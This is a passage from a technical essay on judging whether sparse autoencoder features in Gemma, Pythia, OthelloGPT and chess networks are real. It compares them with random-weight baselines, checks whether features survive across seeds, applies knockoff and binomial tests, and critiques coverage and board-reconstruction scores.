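That model was Gemma-2-2B, and they compared ordinary autoencoders for its twelfth layer with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed random. In one version the decoder directions were random and fixed, and in another they could move only slightly from their random starting points, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A third version had random, fixed encoder weights, so that training could adjust only each feature's threshold and decoder direction. The results for BatchTopK, averaged over three seeds, were:

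| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder random and fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing gives 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers replaced feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still treat its inhabitants as French speakers.

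A language model wrote a description of each of 200 features, and a second one used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. Predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the one with a nearly random decoder. Even with a random encoder, predictions were right more than 70% of the time for about 30% of features. A random direction determines when those features fire, yet people could still have given them plausible names.

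Korznikov and colleagues say that the random versions "match" trained autoencoders, which is a stronger claim than their statistics support. The trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. With three seeds per version, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

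The nearly random decoder can still partly match what it learns in training. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 to a learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of closely matching an arbitrary true direction, but a partial match may be enough for good scores. Their case is stronger under a tighter limit of 0.95, where probing still scored 0.637 and causal editing 0.681. They present these results as a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders rather than of autoencoders themselves, which seems right. When a nearly random autoencoder scores almost as well as a trained one, the scores don't show whether a given feature in the trained one is real or noise.

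### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Even a feature that the autoencoder has recovered correctly may come from the data rather than from anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. Some copies had all their weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. Others were the models before training began. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

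For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the feature. The control scored close to chance. Trained and randomised networks often had similar scores, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. This may matter for OthelloGPT, which has about 25 million parameters and is smaller than any of the Pythia models in the study.

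The features themselves differed. In the trained networks, features in later layers fired most strongly on a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas in the randomised networks they still fired most strongly on only one or a few words. A typical feature from the twelfth layer of an untrained model fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches or shoes.

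Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure is already in the text and that random layers preserve it. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, a sparse combination of different directions with the same coefficients $z$. Random layers may also make the data sparser. The researchers found some support for both explanations in toy models but left open which accounts for the main result.

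An untrained Othello network would similarly pass on information about the last few moves. A feature that fires after a recent move to c2 would then predict a disc on c2 fairly well, even though the network had computed nothing about the board. In a trained network, an odd feature may depend on the position or just on the moves that led to it. Positions that can be reached by different move orders help tell these apart, because the board stays the same while the sequence of moves changes.

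### Features that appear with one seed and not another

A feature that depends on the random numbers with which an autoencoder starts training may not belong to the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often features depend on the random seed. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. An algorithm then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same feature, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

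Autoencoders with 32,768 features shared 42% of them when trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, while those with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The features that fired least often were the least likely to be shared. This fits the derivation above, since a rare feature contributes little to the average loss and training can easily end up with a different one. But plenty of unshared features fired often, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

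Agreement across seeds was lower for larger autoencoders, and higher with longer training or with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. If the same holds for board games, the smaller autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues trained with a sparsity penalty should be more stable than the Leela transcoders. Du and colleagues used ten seeds on OthelloGPT, which makes the comparison possible for Othello.

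A feature missing from another run may still be real. In Paulo and Belrose's data, shared features had better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones were also easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted the firings with a score of 0.865. Its closest match from the other seed had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and no clear meaning, so the second autoencoder did not learn a regularity that the first one had learned.

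Peng and colleagues have a theory that would explain some of this. They assume that a network's activations combine a fixed set of basic features, many more than an autoencoder can hold. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data and the sparsity level, an autoencoder recovers the most common features, and larger ones also recover rarer features. In two models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the features in 4,000-feature autoencoders had matches in every larger one, up to 131,000 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. The directions found by principal component analysis, an older method, usually had no overlap between collections and never more than 15%. If the theory holds for chess, a feature for a rare tactical motif would be among the first that a small autoencoder misses, so its absence would be weak evidence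 about whether the network uses it.

Agreement between seeds is good evidence that a feature isn't an accident of initialisation, but it doesn't show that the feature is meaningful to the network. The feature could still come from a regularity of the data or a systematic fault in the autoencoder's reconstructions. The gain $(r - \lambda/2)^2$ and the frequency of each opening in the training games are the same for every seed, so an error that recurs because an opening is popular could produce much the same feature in run after run.

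### Testing for false discoveries

Anyone who compares thousands of features with dozens of properties will find some matches by chance. An autoencoder with 4,096 features gives 262,144 pairs of a feature and a square, for just one property per square. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical remedy called knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that have no connection to the property in question. The study uses Pythia 70M and asks which features carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative:

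1. Run 4,096 labelled sentences through the model and record the activations of its 32,768 SAE features.
2. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation.
3. Generate a knockoff for each one. The knockoffs are random, but they have the same means and correlations as the real features. The labels play no part in making them.
4. Train one classifier to predict the labels from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful columns to zero.
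5. Give each feature the score $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$, the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
6. Choose the smallest threshold $t$ at which the number of scores at or below $-t$, plus one, is no more than 10% of the number at or above $t$. Select the features that reach it.

The last step works because a feature with no connection to the labels is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores is an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to luck. The threshold was 0.158 and 129 features reached it, so at most 11 can have scored $-0.158$ or lower. On average, no more than 10% of the features selected this way should be false discoveries.

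Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the 512 features "represent noise or spurious correlations", but the test can't show that. A feature that fires on full stops wouldn't be expected to predict sentiment, but it may still be a good feature. The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to imitate the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution, which poorly matches features that are exactly zero on most inputs. The second step also discards the features that fire weakly or rarely, which are the most suspect.

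For a board-game model, one could replace sentiment with a property of the board state. Successive positions in a game share most of their pieces, so they are not independent samples, but taking one position from each game would solve that. A harder problem is that a feature can be genuinely associated with the wrong property. For example, a feature for a disc on h1 could pass a knockoff test for stability. Enkhbayar acknowledges that such an association doesn't show that a feature has any causal role in the model.

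### What a random direction would look like on an Othello board

Some of these tests have already been run on board-game models. Besides the test with the ten Othello seeds, Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues found SAEs extract considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from one with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues studied language models, an image model and artificial data, and Enkhbayar studied a single language model, so neither study covers a board-game network.

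The random encoder would probably be the most useful of the missing tests, because one can estimate its results. OthelloGPT represents each square's content along its own direction. A random direction in 512 dimensions overlaps a little with all 64 of them, and by chance about three squares will have an overlap, positive or negative, more than twice the typical size. Suppose that own discs occupy each square half the time, independently, and that the activations contain nothing else. Among the top 1% of firings, a square with typical overlap would then hold an own disc about 17 percentage points more or less often than usual, and a square with twice that overlap would differ by about 33 points.

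If the map leaves out the smaller differences, a random direction will show a few scattered squares, much like c2, f7 and h4. The full map is more informative because a random direction's values would range gradually from large to small across the board, while a feature that depended on three squares would have values near zero on most of the others. Real Othello squares are correlated, so these patterns are only a rough guide. The proper comparison would be an autoencoder trained on OthelloGPT with a random encoder.

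## The view that such features are units of the model's own that match no human concept

A network need not divide the board the way players do. OthelloGPT is trained only to predict legal moves, and it may do this using facts about small groups of squares that players have never needed to name. A feature for such a fact would look odd on a map and match no human concept, but it would still reflect the network's computation. Researchers debated this possibility after an experiment in which an autoencoder seemed to miss most of the board.

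### Nine facts out of 180

In a 2024 report, Robert Huben and four colleagues tested whether an SAE would discover the contents of each square without labels. They trained their own copy of OthelloGPT and used its layer 6 activations. Each of the 64 squares can hold the player's own disc, hold an opposing disc or be empty, which makes 192 facts. Linear probes identified 180 of these with an AUROC above 0.9, missing only the 12 facts about the four central squares. Huben and colleagues counted how many of the SAE's 1,024 features exceeded the same threshold.

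Nine features did, and all nine detected whether a square was empty. This is easy for the network to compute. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* explains that the network only has to track whether the square has already appeared in the list of moves, and that some attention heads in its first layer pass that information on. Colour is harder to compute because discs flip. The best colour feature scored 0.86 and was for a corner, where discs never flip. The best score away from the corners was 0.83.

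Huben then trained the SAE with ten different random seeds. The runs kept finding squares in the corners and in the ring around the centre, where play begins, so the gaps were not caused by random initialisation.

Other researchers suspected that the results came from using a weak network. Huben's copy of Li and colleagues' network was trained on 640,000 games instead of 20 million, and it predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original. But another group soon reported very similar results from the original network, so the copy's weakness can't be the main explanation.

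They also suspected that the SAE was at fault. It looked undertrained, and one critic suggested using 10 or 100 times as much data. It also had tied weights, meaning that the encoder and decoder shared the same directions. Huben untied the weights and tried earlier layers, which raised the count from 9 to 33 out of 180 facts, but the squares between the inner ring and the edge were still mostly missing. Huben acknowledged that he had not tested how well the network predicts moves when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations, so the SAE may have been poor in general. Cao and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment among those showing that SAEs recover board states, but recovering so few of the facts is weak support for that claim.

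The deeper objection was that researchers can't choose a network's ontology, the set of things into which it divides its world. A probe is trained to detect whatever its labels specify, but nothing makes an SAE's features match those labels. One critic thought "this move is legal" was the only fact one could safely expect to find. Huben agreed with the principle and thought it made the result more worrying. An SAE could find plenty of features that people can interpret and still miss a description of the world that the network contains and people would understand.

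Later work supports Huben on one point, that single squares are among the things this network represents. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a probe for each square on layer 5, removed the directions it used from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance. The network therefore has only one linear representation of each square, and the edits by Nanda and colleagues show that it uses this representation to choose moves.

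*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) gives the critics some support. It separates the facts about the board that affect the next legal move from those that don't. OthelloGPT learns both kinds, because facts that are useless now may help with later moves or may share circuits with useful ones. But training directly favours only the useful facts, which biases the network towards grouping boards by the moves they allow. If OthelloGPT favours certain categories, they are probably based more on which moves are possible than on where the pieces are.

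A more practical suggestion was that the SAE had encoded the board in larger pieces. Long runs of discs of one colour are common in Othello, and one feature for a whole run might be more efficient than a feature for each disc. Another researcher, who trained SAEs on the original network, reported that those for later layers mostly learned combinations of a few neighbouring squares. Huben had also found a feature of this kind. It fired most strongly when all five squares from f2 to f6 held white discs. It also fired weakly when e2 to e6 were all white, although the two runs share no squares, so "white discs from f2 to f6" can't be an exact description of the feature.

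Huben's pass mark of 0.9 AUROC would exclude nearly all such features. If a feature fires only when a fact is true, and in a share $r$ of those cases, its AUROC is $(1 + r)/2$. To reach 0.9 for "white disc on f4", the feature for the run would have to fire in 80% of all positions with a white disc there, which it can't do because f4 is often white when the rest of the run is not. The count of nine therefore doesn't show whether the SAE failed to capture the board or divided it differently. Scores that reward precision without requiring high recall avoid this problem.

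### Why combinations are cheap

The sparsity penalty favours features that combine several components, as the earlier calculation for own discs on c2, f7 and h4 showed. When two components of length one are present together and at right angles, the penalty is $2\lambda$ for separate features and about $1.41\lambda$ for a joint feature. If the SAE instead limits the number of active features, the joint feature counts as one towards that limit and separate features count as two.

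The joint feature does not improve sparsity when only one component is present. But on a board, a square always appears with its neighbours. When c3 holds an own disc, c4 must be own, opposing or empty, so three joint features cover all the possibilities and a plain feature for "own disc on c3" is redundant. This is a form of the feature splitting to which Lin and colleagues attribute low recall in Leela. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a punctuation feature in a language model may split into features for commas, full stops and question marks, even if the network uses the broader category.

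Splitting can also be partial. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a feature for words starting with S that fails to fire on "short", because the feature for "short" already encodes that the word starts with S. The paper reproduces this effect, called absorption, with four artificial directions and an SAE with four features. The SAE recovered each direction perfectly when the directions were active independently, but absorption occurred when one was active only alongside another.

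The perfect recovery shows that an SAE does not bundle everything it can. But in that test one direction was active 25% of the time and the others 5%, so they seldom coincided, and four features left no room for combinations. Othello is at the other extreme, since all 64 squares are in some state at every move. Suppose that each square's state contributes a vector of length one, at right angles to those of the other squares. An SAE could divide the board into groups of squares and give each group one feature for every combination of states:

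| Squares in a group | Features needed | Active at once | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 64 | 64.0λ |
| 2 | 288 | 32 | 45.3λ |
| 3 | 570 | 22 | 37.4λ |
| 4 | 1,296 | 16 | 32.0λ |
| 5 | 2,997 | 13 | 28.8λ |
| 6 | 7,371 | 11 | 26.5λ |

Where the board doesn't divide evenly, the leftover squares form a smaller group. The features in every row can reconstruct the board perfectly. Huben's SAE, with 1,024 features and about 122 active at once, had ample room for the first row. It also had room for groups of three, which have a 42% lower sparsity penalty. An SAE with 8,192 features has room for groups of six, so a larger SAE may describe the board in less recognisable pieces than a small one.

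Real SAEs won't follow the table exactly, because a combination of squares is harder to read from noisy activations than a single square, and the activations contain more than the board. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) trains SAEs on artificial data in which up to 100 known directions are each active a fifth of the time. The same set-up with 64 squares, each always in one of three states, would test the calculation directly.

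The figures in the table are also the same whichever squares are grouped. In practice, squares whose contents are correlated need fewer features, because many combinations of their contents almost never occur. This favours runs and close neighbours. Efficiency alone is therefore a good reason to expect compound features, but a weaker reason to expect one for squares as far apart as c2, f7 and h4.

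The argument also doesn't show that the network uses the combinations. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a penalty for features that decompose into simpler ones, which could help check this. In GPT-2 large, the resulting features fired together less often and were easier to describe, and the effect grew with the size of the penalty. In OthelloGPT, such a penalty should split a combination into single squares if it exists only in the SAE, but leave it intact if the network gives it its own direction. No one seems to have published an attempt at this test.

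### Rules about a few squares

Neurons provide more direct evidence, because they are part of the network whether or not anyone trains an SAE. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied how the network works out the board and the legal moves. Their best guess is that the network combines many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. They present this as an interim finding and don't rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

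A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one rule through the network. The rule concerns a4, b4, c4 and d4, a line of squares running inward from the edge. If a player has just moved to a4, and b4 and c4 are not empty, a neuron in the second layer pushes the network's representation of b4, c4 and d4 towards "theirs". This is correct from the next player's point of view if the move has flipped the discs along the line.

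But the move may have flipped discs along some other line. In 7 of the 50 games examined, b4 or c4 belonged to the next player after the move, and the neuron fired anyway. The network usually took longer to reach the right answer in these games. In six other games, b4 or c4 was empty and the neuron did not fire. The note traces the check on b4 to a first-layer neuron that suppresses the rule if b4 is not yet in the list of moves.

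This neuron is a good example of a unit that matches no human concept. Its rule is easy to write down, but no player would use it, because a player can see which discs flip. The neuron is only one influence among many, and in the note's most closely examined case, the rule accounts for 20% to 25% of the change in the network's estimate for c4.

A reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* explained why a transformer might need rules that are only usually right. Working out which discs a move flips requires knowing the board before the move. OthelloGPT finishes computing that board only in its later layers, and the early layers at the next move don't have access to the finished result, so they can use only partial information about the board.

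Another reader questioned whether a bag of rules is the opposite of an algorithm. An ordinary program that finds legal moves contains a few nested loops, but a processor running it performs a long series of local checks. If all the checks ran at once, they would look unrelated. On this view, a single odd feature in OthelloGPT would be one of these checks, and the individual units can have no name even if the whole model has a short description.

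For legal moves, the rules are closer to something a player would recognise. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that detect groups of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 in 60,000 positions. When they switched off such neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, while that of other squares changed by 0.03%. Switching them off in the last layer instead raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15% on average. Neurons that fire for the same kind of pattern can therefore push the prediction in opposite directions.

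The network also has neurons that fire according to the move number, largely regardless of which moves the players have made. These clock neurons may help the network predict which squares are likely to be playable at that stage. They also create a real risk that a feature that appears to represent stable edges only marks late positions.

SAE features can have the same form as these rules. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a much smaller Othello model, with 6 layers and 128 dimensions, and fitted SAEs to the output of each attention and MLP layer. Earlier layers had features for the latest move, middle layers had features for discs on particular squares, and the last two had features for empty squares and legal moves. These features cover every type of fact that earlier researchers had found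 with probes, but He and colleagues don't report what share of the squares has a feature.

They then gave the model a random game and examined the feature that fired most strongly in the third attention layer. It represented the contents of six squares at once. Its three largest contributions came from different moves: one of the player's own discs from two moves earlier, three opposing discs from the previous move, and a disc that the latest move flipped. A feature behind the third contribution detected this flip by acting as an AND gate on three consecutive moves along one line.

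It is fairly reassuring that He and colleagues chose this feature as the strongest in that layer instead of searching for a tidy example. However, they say they present selected cases with clean structures, and the three largest contributions accounted for only a small part of the feature's activation. Most of the other contributions had the same or nearly the same meaning. It is also hard to tell how much of the combination comes from the network and how much from the SAE, for the reasons in the table above.

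### A rule that looks like noise

Singh and colleagues developed a general way to write what a neuron detects as a logical formula. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions joined by AND, and the formula joins the paths that lead to high activations with OR. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

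Such formulas show how a feature for c2, f7 and h4 could make sense. The three squares don't lie on a common line, so no single pattern for a legal move ends on more than one of them. But all three are in line with h7. Here M stands for an own disc, T for an opposing disc and the asterisk for an empty square:

```
     a b c d e f g h
  1  . . . . . . . .
  2  . . M . . . . .
  3  . . . T . . . .
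  4  . . . . T . . M
  5  . . . . . T . T
  6  . . . . . . T T
  7  . . . . . M T *
  8  . . . . . . . .
```

Suppose that the player to move can play h7 if an unbroken line of opposing discs connects it to one of the player's own discs on f7, h4 or c2, and that a feature fires when at least one of these three lines is complete. A map of where the player's own discs are unusually common when the feature fires would mark c2, f7 and h4. It would not mark h7, which is always empty when the feature fires. A researcher who looked for a named concept among the three marked squares would find none and might dismiss the feature as noise.

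Every player has the concept "h7 is a legal move". Sixteen patterns make h7 legal, and this feature covers three of them. A player would have no reason to group those three, but a network that spreads the sixteen patterns over several neurons might well do so. The feature would then be part of a familiar concept, divided in a way that means nothing to people.

If the explanation is right, the feature should never fire when h7 is occupied, and g7, h5 and h6 should hold opposing discs more often than usual. Long lines are rarer than short ones, so c2 should normally stand out less than f7. If the map of own discs shows no decrease on h7, the explanation is wrong.

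### How much a formula can fit

A long enough formula can fit any feature perfectly by listing every position in which the feature fires, joined by ORs, but such a list explains nothing. The formula for h7 is more useful only because it is short and makes predictions about new positions.

Singh and colleagues limited their trees to four questions on any path and required every path to cover at least 50 positions in the 6,000 training games. The questions came from a list of 320 facts, which covered the three possible states of each square, the latest move, and which discs it flipped. A tree of this size has at most 15 questions, and if each of its 16 endings is labelled "on" or "off", there are about $2^{141}$ possible trees. Choosing the best of them is equivalent to getting about 141 yes-or-no guesses right by luck, which is very few compared with thousands of games, so chance matches are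 not a serious concern for trees of this size.

A formula can still fit for the wrong reason, because neighbouring squares tend to change together and the formula may name one square when the neuron depends on another. The 70% threshold also allows a neuron to do something else part of the time. A random direction might pass too if it happened to depend mostly on a few squares, but under the rough assumptions used earlier, with independent squares, the four most influential squares would account for only about 30% of the variance. Such a direction is also a weighted sum, so a linear regression should describe it better than a tree. Singh and colleagues found that trees described OthelloGPT's neurons better, which is some evidence of real AND conditions. Fitting the same trees to the neurons of an untrained copy of the model would be a more direct check.

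The limit on length also prevents the trees from expressing some longer conditions. The line from h7 to c2, for example, involves six squares, and a tree with only four tests can't express the whole condition. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss conditions with five or more parts. The 1,135 neurons below the threshold may therefore include some that follow longer rules and some that follow none.

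Switching neurons off provides the best evidence that the formulas are more than good fits. For each playable square, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, usually one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose formulas matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. Outside the central sixteen squares, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the matching pattern and 0.76% with the other. Near the centre the contrast was weaker. Even with the matching pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, so the network must also recognise the move in ways the formulas do not capture.

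## What activation patterns can show

The easiest evidence to collect about a feature is a record of when it activates. The usual method is to list the positions that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. With 64 squares to compare, these positions nearly always share some property, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Fourteen out of twenty

Suppose that c2 is "mine" in 14 of the 20 positions where an Othello feature fires most strongly. At the same move numbers, c2 is usually "mine" 45% of the time, so we would expect nine. If the feature had nothing to do with c2 and the positions were independent, the chance of 14 or more would be

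$$\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.45^k\,0.55^{20-k} \approx 0.021$$

A 2% chance is weak evidence here, because nobody picked c2 in advance and there are 192 square states. If all of them had a usual rate of 45%, about four would reach 14 out of 20 by luck. The rates for a square's three states add up to 100%, so they can't all be 45%, but the estimate is good enough to show the problem. The map of a meaningless feature could easily show c2, f7, h4 and one more square. Neighbouring squares also tend to change colour together, so lucky squares often come in groups, which look more like a concept, although the average number of lucky squares stays the same.

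A stricter threshold helps when testing a single feature, since the expected number of the 192 square states that would reach 17 out of 20 by chance is only about 0.05. But across all 4,096 features of an autoencoder, about two feature-state pairs would reach even 19 out of 20 by chance.

A better remedy is to test on new positions, for example by checking only c2 in 500 firings from games that weren't used to make the original list. If the feature is unrelated to c2, the square should be "mine" in about 225 of them, and 95% of the time the count will be between 203 and 247. If the true rate is 70%, the count should be about 350, eleven standard deviations above 225. Even a true rate of 52% would usually be detectable.

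The new firings should be about as strong as the old ones, because a feature's weak firings may follow a different pattern. If the 20 strongest came from 100,000 positions, finding 500 of similar strength takes about 2.5 million positions, which are easy to get when a program can generate random games. Each firing should also come from a different game.

A new random seed may not give a fresh sample of games. Cao and colleagues used a public file of 990,623 Othello games, sorted by opening moves. Changing the seed replaced about 80% of the games they drew, but the new ones came from the same small part of the file. The file's size limit had also cut off many of the games starting with e6, which made up 10.8% of the total instead of the 25% that the board's symmetry implies. A lopsided pattern in a feature's map could therefore come from this file rather than from the network.

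### Matching the move number

The 45% in the example was the rate at the same move numbers, which matters because the board fills up during the game. After move $t$, an Othello board holds $t + 4$ discs. If each side has half of them, the average square is "mine" about 27% of the time over a whole game, but 42% of the time at move 50.

A feature might mark only move 50, much as the clock neurons in OthelloGPT mark stages of the game. In its 500 firings, the average square would be "mine" about 15 percentage points more often than in positions from whole games. That difference is nearly eight standard deviations, and more data would only make the misleading result look more certain. Comparing the firings with other positions from move 50 removes the excess.

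Cao and colleagues call the move number the strongest nuisance variable in their study of illegal moves. Most of their eligible games had the tested move at move 20, so they evaluated their detector on 20 games at each of 25 move numbers. They also measured chance performance by scoring one legal move against another from the same game. Their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.4875 on this comparison, with a 95% interval that included 0.5.

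For a feature's map, we can likewise draw two sets of positions in which the feature does not fire, with the same move numbers as its firings, and count the squares on which the two sets differ. This count shows how many squares stand out by chance. It also allows for correlated squares and unequal rates, which the binomial calculation ignores.

These checks rule out chance matches and features that only track the move number. A feature that passes them may be a board-level concept, a compound feature or an artefact of something in the data, such as a popular chess opening.

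### Coverage and board reconstruction

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues introduced two scores for how well an autoencoder's features, taken together, match a list of board state properties. Write $\phi_{i,t}$ for the yes-or-no signal that feature $i$ is above a fraction $t$ of its maximum, and $G$ for the list of properties. The first score, coverage, is

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\,\max_t\,\max_i\,F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

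Coverage is the F1 score of the feature that best classifies each property, averaged over all properties. It is 1 if every property has a feature that fires exactly when the property holds.

Board reconstruction takes three steps:

1. In 1,000 games, find the properties that each feature predicts with a precision of at least 95%.
2. In 1,000 other games, predict that a property holds whenever at least one of its high-precision features fires.
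3. Compare each predicted board with the true one, using the F1 score, and average over all positions.

In symbols, with $\hat{b}_t(x)$ for the board predicted at threshold $t$ and $b(x)$ for the true one,

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\max_t\,F_1(\hat{b}_t(x);\, b(x))$$

These are the best results for the contents of squares after the sixth layer:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
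|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between coverage and reconstruction matters for odd features. A feature for a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3 helps to reconstruct both squares, but its low recall makes it a poor match for either, as with the features that Huben's count missed. We would therefore expect an autoencoder full of compound features to have high reconstruction and moderate coverage, whether or not the network uses the combinations.

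A feature that only marks one chess opening can pass the 95% rule because it has high precision for every piece that the opening fixes in place. It then raises the reconstruction score even if the network never uses it. Rare features can also pass by luck. Cao and colleagues' version of the test accepts a feature after ten firings. A property with a usual rate of 45% holds in ten out of ten random positions with probability 0.00034. For 1,000 features with ten firings each and 128 such properties, that makes about 44 false labels. The second set of games lowers the overall score for such mistakes but doesn't show which features caused them.

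The Othello coverage figures also look too low. Cao and colleagues point out that the published code omits empty squares, which leaves 128 properties, but still divides by 192, so the score can't exceed 0.667. If this applies to the figures above, the trained network's 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 of about 0.78.

Researchers still use these scores, mainly to compare autoencoders. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found little difference between its new design and older ones on either score, but Cao and colleagues found large differences. Eight designs with roughly the same number of active features had reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938, although three were trained on rescaled activations. All eight were trained on the same layer of the same network, so the share of features that look odd must depend partly on the autoencoder. *Playing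 Dumb* (2026), which studies the chess model Maia-2, searches over autoencoder settings and tracks how well the best features match 93 labelled chess concepts. This search is a sensible way to get usable features, but it favours autoencoders whose features people already recognise.

### What an untrained network scores

An autoencoder applied to an untrained network can find only structure that comes from the input or from chance. Autoencoders applied to trained networks reconstruct the contents of squares far better, so as a whole they must pick up structure that the networks learned in training.

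For broader chess concepts, the gap is sometimes small. Here are some of the F1 scores, with "trained" and "untrained" referring to the network:

| Property of the side to move | Probe, trained | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained | Reconstruction, trained | Reconstruction, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
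| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| A piece is pinned (either side) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The trained network's coverage for "has a queen" is 0.96, but an untrained network does almost as well, so the score alone doesn't show that the trained network has a feature for queens. The untrained network does well because queens tend to leave the board as the game goes on, and the move number can be inferred from the length of the text. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such scores to the move number and to patterns in the text, such as the special notation for castling.

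Common properties get high scores for an even simpler reason. If a property holds in a share $p$ of positions, a feature that always fires has precision $p$ and recall 1, so its F1 score is

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For $p = 0.35$ the formula gives 0.52. If the side to move can give check in about a third of positions, a feature that always fires would match the untrained network's 0.52 without using any information about the position, and the trained network's best feature is hardly better. The same formula roughly explains the untrained Othello network's score. Each colour occupies the average square 27% of the time, so a feature that always fires gets about 0.42, and multiplying by 128/192 gives 0.28, close to the reported 0.27. An F1 score therefore means little unless we know how common the property is.

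Pins are the standard example of a board-level concept, and the best single feature for them scores 0.33, against 0.25 in the untrained network. This is weak evidence that any feature represents pins in general. But as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, low coverage means little unless the network represents the property. A probe trained with labels reaches only 0.67 for pins, so the network may have no linear representation of them for an autoencoder to find.

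### Precise features with poor scores

A low F1 score can also hide a very reliable feature. Suppose that a property holds in 2% of positions and a feature fires in 0.2%. In 100,000 positions, the property holds 2,000 times and the feature fires 200 times, 190 of them when the property holds. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 190 out of 2,000, or 9.5%, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.095}{0.95 + 0.095} \approx 0.17$$

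Suppose a feature is active in 200 positions, and 190 of them have a certain property. Luck can't explain this, because only about four of 200 random positions would have the property. The feature would count fully toward board reconstruction, but its coverage score would be only 0.17 because it is inactive in nine out of ten positions that have the property. That is a good reason not to name the feature after the property.

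Interpreting the feature requires finding what distinguishes the 190 cases from the other 1,810. If a short rule also distinguishes such cases in new games, the feature probably stands for something narrower than the property. If all 190 come from one opening, the feature is more likely to be an artefact. If no rule works, the autoencoder may have split the property among several features in a way that has no meaning to people.

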